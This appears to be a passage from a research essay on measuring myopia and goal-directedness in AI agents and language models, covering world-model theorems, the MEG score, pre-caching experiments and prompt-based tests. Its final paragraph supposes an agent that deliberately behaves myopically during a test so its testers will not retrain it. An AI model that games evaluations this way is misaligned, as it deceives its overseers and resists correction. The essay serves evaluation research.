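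We can still learn something from the policy. If the agent chooses a over b in order to reach s′, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there. If we already knew one of the probabilities, we could turn this into a bound. For example, if b leads to s′ with probability 0.3, then a does so with probability at least 0.3. But the theorem shows that we can't learn such a probability from the policy alone.

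The two theorems also leave a gap, because depth counts sub-goals, not time steps. Reaching a distant room is a goal of depth 1 even if it takes a hundred steps. Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 covers only goals for the next step, so neither applies to an agent that is good only at reaching distant rooms.

### From competence to a world model

Theorem 1 lets us infer that a competent agent has a model of the world, but an incompetent agent may have an accurate model too. It may plan badly with the model or not pursue long-term goals. Failing to extract a world model from an agent is therefore weak evidence that it is myopic.

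The theorem is more useful for ruling out ignorance. If a network reliably carries out long sequences of instructions that involve investing and receiving bonuses, its policy must encode roughly how likely investing is to produce a bonus. If the network still takes instead of investing when we ask it only to earn reward, it probably does so despite having that information. But *General agents contain world models* stresses that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it uses it to plan at all.

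The experiments in the paper suggest that the extraction can work even when the theorem's assumptions fail. They used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and agents with between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for them. Yet with goals of depth 100, the average error in the extracted probabilities was only 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. These agents planned with an explicit world model, though the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can recover a known model, but they don't test whether networks trained without an explicit world model acquire one.

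Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but language models usually sample their outputs. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent that chooses between the bets by tossing a coin achieves a failure rate of 1/2, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also reports extensions to partly observable environments and to agents competent at fewer goals.

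Related work infers an agent's causal knowledge from its ability to adapt when its environment changes. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, explains that the first results covered only tasks in which the decision affects the utility directly, as D1 affects R1. He and a colleague have since extended them to tasks in which the effect passes through other variables, as when D1 affects R2 through S2. He also proposes to study imperfect agents' causal beliefs, including which parts of the environment they consider safe to manipulate. This could help distinguish an agent that doesn't know what investing does from one that knows but doesn't care.

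### Scoring behaviour against two goals

Another approach is to ask which goal predicts the agent's behaviour better, immediate reward or the sum of rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* provides a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate the score for a given utility, we consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. For each level, we find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible. These policies serve as predictions of how agents of varying competence would behave if they pursued that utility. The score of the actual policy π is

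MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π*(d | o) − log(1/k)) | π],

where the maximum is over the predicted policies π*, and the sum is over the agent's decisions. At each decision, d is the action taken, o is what the agent observes, and k is the number of available actions. The score measures how much better the best prediction does than guessing uniformly at random.

Suppose a mouse can see which of two squares holds some cheese. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the agent cannot affect the utility.

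We can compare immediate with summed reward in take-or-invest, though the paper doesn't. With a fixed bonus, the comparison fails because an agent that consistently minimises a utility scores as high as one that maximises it. An agent that always takes therefore scores 0.69 both for immediate reward, which it maximises, and for undiscounted summed reward, which it minimises at D1. A possible fix, mentioned in the paper, is to make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

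Varying the bonus gives a better comparison. Suppose the bonus is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the agent sees which before D1, and the agent always takes at D2. Without discounting, taking at D1 gives a total 1 higher than investing when the bonus is 0 and 1 lower when it is 2. In both cases, taking at D1 gives an immediate reward 1 higher than investing.

| Behaviour at D1 | Score for immediate reward | Score for summed reward |
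|---|---|---|
| Always takes | 0.69 | 0 |
| Invests only when the bonus is 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Does the same with 20 per cent errors | 0 | 0.19 |

The third row shows why both scores are useful. A clumsy farsighted agent has a low score for summed reward, but its score for immediate reward is even lower. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* found a similar effect of errors in a simulated world where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower it scored for the goal it was pursuing.

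But we cannot use the table to tell a myopic agent from one with a low γ. Every γ below 1/2 gets the same score, 0.69, because an agent with such a γ always takes when the bonus is at most 2.

The score can also reflect a side effect rather than a goal. If we measure how well the agent's behaviour fits some utility that depends only on S2, an agent that always takes gets a score of 0.69, because it behaves exactly as if it wanted to avoid having invested, even though it may not care about S2 at all. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with language models. If we allow any utility over the text a model produces, some utility will fit almost anything it writes.

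A theorem in the paper makes it even harder to identify myopia from a high score for a near variable. If an agent can affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer variable is at least as high, as long as we allow any utility over each. According to the paper, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps us detect farsighted agents without watching them for a week, but a farsighted agent may score just as high for tomorrow as a myopic one.

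### Computing ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In ordinary pre-training, it learns to predict the next token of existing texts. At each position it also produces hidden states, internal results that it can use at later positions. Researchers can often predict later tokens from these hidden states, which seems to suggest that the model is planning.

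Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why what a model calculates at one token can be useful for later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model calculates something specifically because it will be useful later. Under "breadcrumbs", it calculates only what it needs for the present token, and the results happen to be useful later.

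To tell these apart, they trained models in a way that blocks pre-caching. During normal training, an error at one position changes how the model computes at earlier positions. In their myopic training, later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer affect how the model learns to produce them. The ideal result is a set of parameters θ̃ that minimises

Σ ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

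over θ, where ℓ_i is the expected error at position i, θ̃ governs the earlier positions, and θ governs the present one. A myopic model is thus the best possible at each position, given a past that it does not try to improve. This has the same form as the performatively stable models discussed earlier. The myopia gap is the difference in total error between the best myopic model and the best model overall.

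Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which computing ahead was useful. At each position, the model had to output either its current number or, with probability p, the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. Calculating the function for each number as it arrived was much easier than calculating all ten values at the end. Ordinary models did this, and their error, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. The ordinary models computed ahead even when p was 0.01 and about 90 per cent of the values they prepared would never be needed.

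The difference was much smaller on natural language. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on text sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present token, using the ordinary model's past hidden states | 3.26 |
| Unable to read earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

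The myopia gap was therefore 0.12, small compared with the 2.05 that the model lost when it couldn't use the past at all. The third row shows how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up at each token to prepare for later ones, which was only 0.02. So most of the information that GPT-2 passes forward seems to be breadcrumbs.

Larger models appeared to do more pre-caching. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. However, they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap could reflect the difficulty of adapting to a new method. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long. The results are good evidence that pre-caching becomes more useful as models grow, but they don't show how much of it today's far larger models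 do.

### Computing ahead and acting for later reward

A model that pre-caches may give up some accuracy on the current token for more accuracy on later ones. This helps only through the model's hidden states. The training text is already fixed, so predicting one token instead of another cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict. Ordinary pre-training therefore encourages a model to prepare for later tokens, but not to choose its tokens for their effects on what comes next.

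Suppose a model writing a poem chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, and the rhyme affects the words it then writes. The model has computed ahead, but it may do this only because poets do. Since poets plan their rhymes, the next word of a poem often depends on a rhyme that comes later. The model can predict that word well without valuing the finished poem.

A model can therefore have one kind of myopia without the other. A model trained with MONA can compute ahead within a response, even though its training doesn't reward it for what happens in later steps. Conversely, developers could block pre-caching, as Wu and colleagues did, and then reward the model for the outcome of a whole conversation. Training would still reinforce words that led to a better outcome later, so the model could learn to choose words for their later effects.

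To find out whether a system acts for the sake of later reward, we would need to know how its representations of the future affect its actions. *General agents contain world models* cites studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that agents may learn to plan even if their designers gave them no explicit world model. In such studies, researchers typically look for internal activity that represents some feature of the world, change that activity, and check whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed.

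A similar experiment could test for myopia in take-or-invest. Suppose we found the activity that represents how much reward will follow from investing. If we raised the represented value from 3 to 12 and the agent switched to investing, its choice would depend on later reward. If the agent still chose to take, but used the same activity when we asked it to predict R2, it would have the information without using it in its choice. This would directly test a network with fixed weights, but it could easily miss a second representation that the agent uses when it chooses. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that such methods could eventually hold up better than behavioural scores when circumstances change, but in 2024 it described them as being at an early stage.

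### Changing the pay-offs in a prompt

A tester can simply tell a language model that the bonus has risen. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar advantage with humans, who usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions have different consequences.

A tester can use such a statement to measure time preference. The tester offers the model 1 point now or x points later, and raises x until the model switches to the later option. If it switches at x = 1.25 for a delay of one step, its choices fit a γ of 0.8. The tester can then vary the delay, as before, and reword the questions to check that the answer is stable.

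But this number may not describe the model's own preferences. A model that has learned from human writing may answer as an impatient person would, even if it doesn't discount anything when it acts for itself. It may also follow what seem to be the prompt's instructions. The tester can separate these possibilities by changing the stated objective as well as the pay-offs. The table shows what three systems would do at D1 with a bonus of 12.

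| Objective in the prompt | Follows the stated objective | Own γ of 0.9 | Own γ of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most points this turn | take | invest | take |
| Most points in total | invest | invest | take |

The first system has no fixed γ because its horizon depends on the instruction. Any γ that we measure describes the model together with its prompt. This suggests that the model could act myopically on request, which might reassure a developer, but it could still look far ahead when a user asks it to.

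A statement in a prompt therefore counts as the intervention test only if the model understands the new pay-offs, believes that they apply to its present choice, and pursues the points rather than treating them as part of a story. If these conditions hold and the model responds to a change in the later pay-off alone, we can conclude that it takes later reward into account with that prompt. If it does not respond, one of the conditions may have failed. The earlier checks on predictions and immediate pay-offs can rule out some of these failures.

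Testing whether a model responds to bonuses stated in a prompt provides little evidence about what training selected for, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model might respond to the bonuses because training rewarded it for following instructions one response at a time. In that case, its training was myopic, even though the model makes farsighted choices when prompted to.

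A capable farsighted agent might also take deliberately during a test. Suppose it has γ = 0.9 and expects its testers to retrain it if it invests, which would lose it L points at the next step. With a bonus of 12, investing is worth 0.9 × (12 − L), so the agent takes if L is more than about 10.9. Testers could remove this reason to take by making retraining seem unlikely, but they would need to know what the agent believes about the test.
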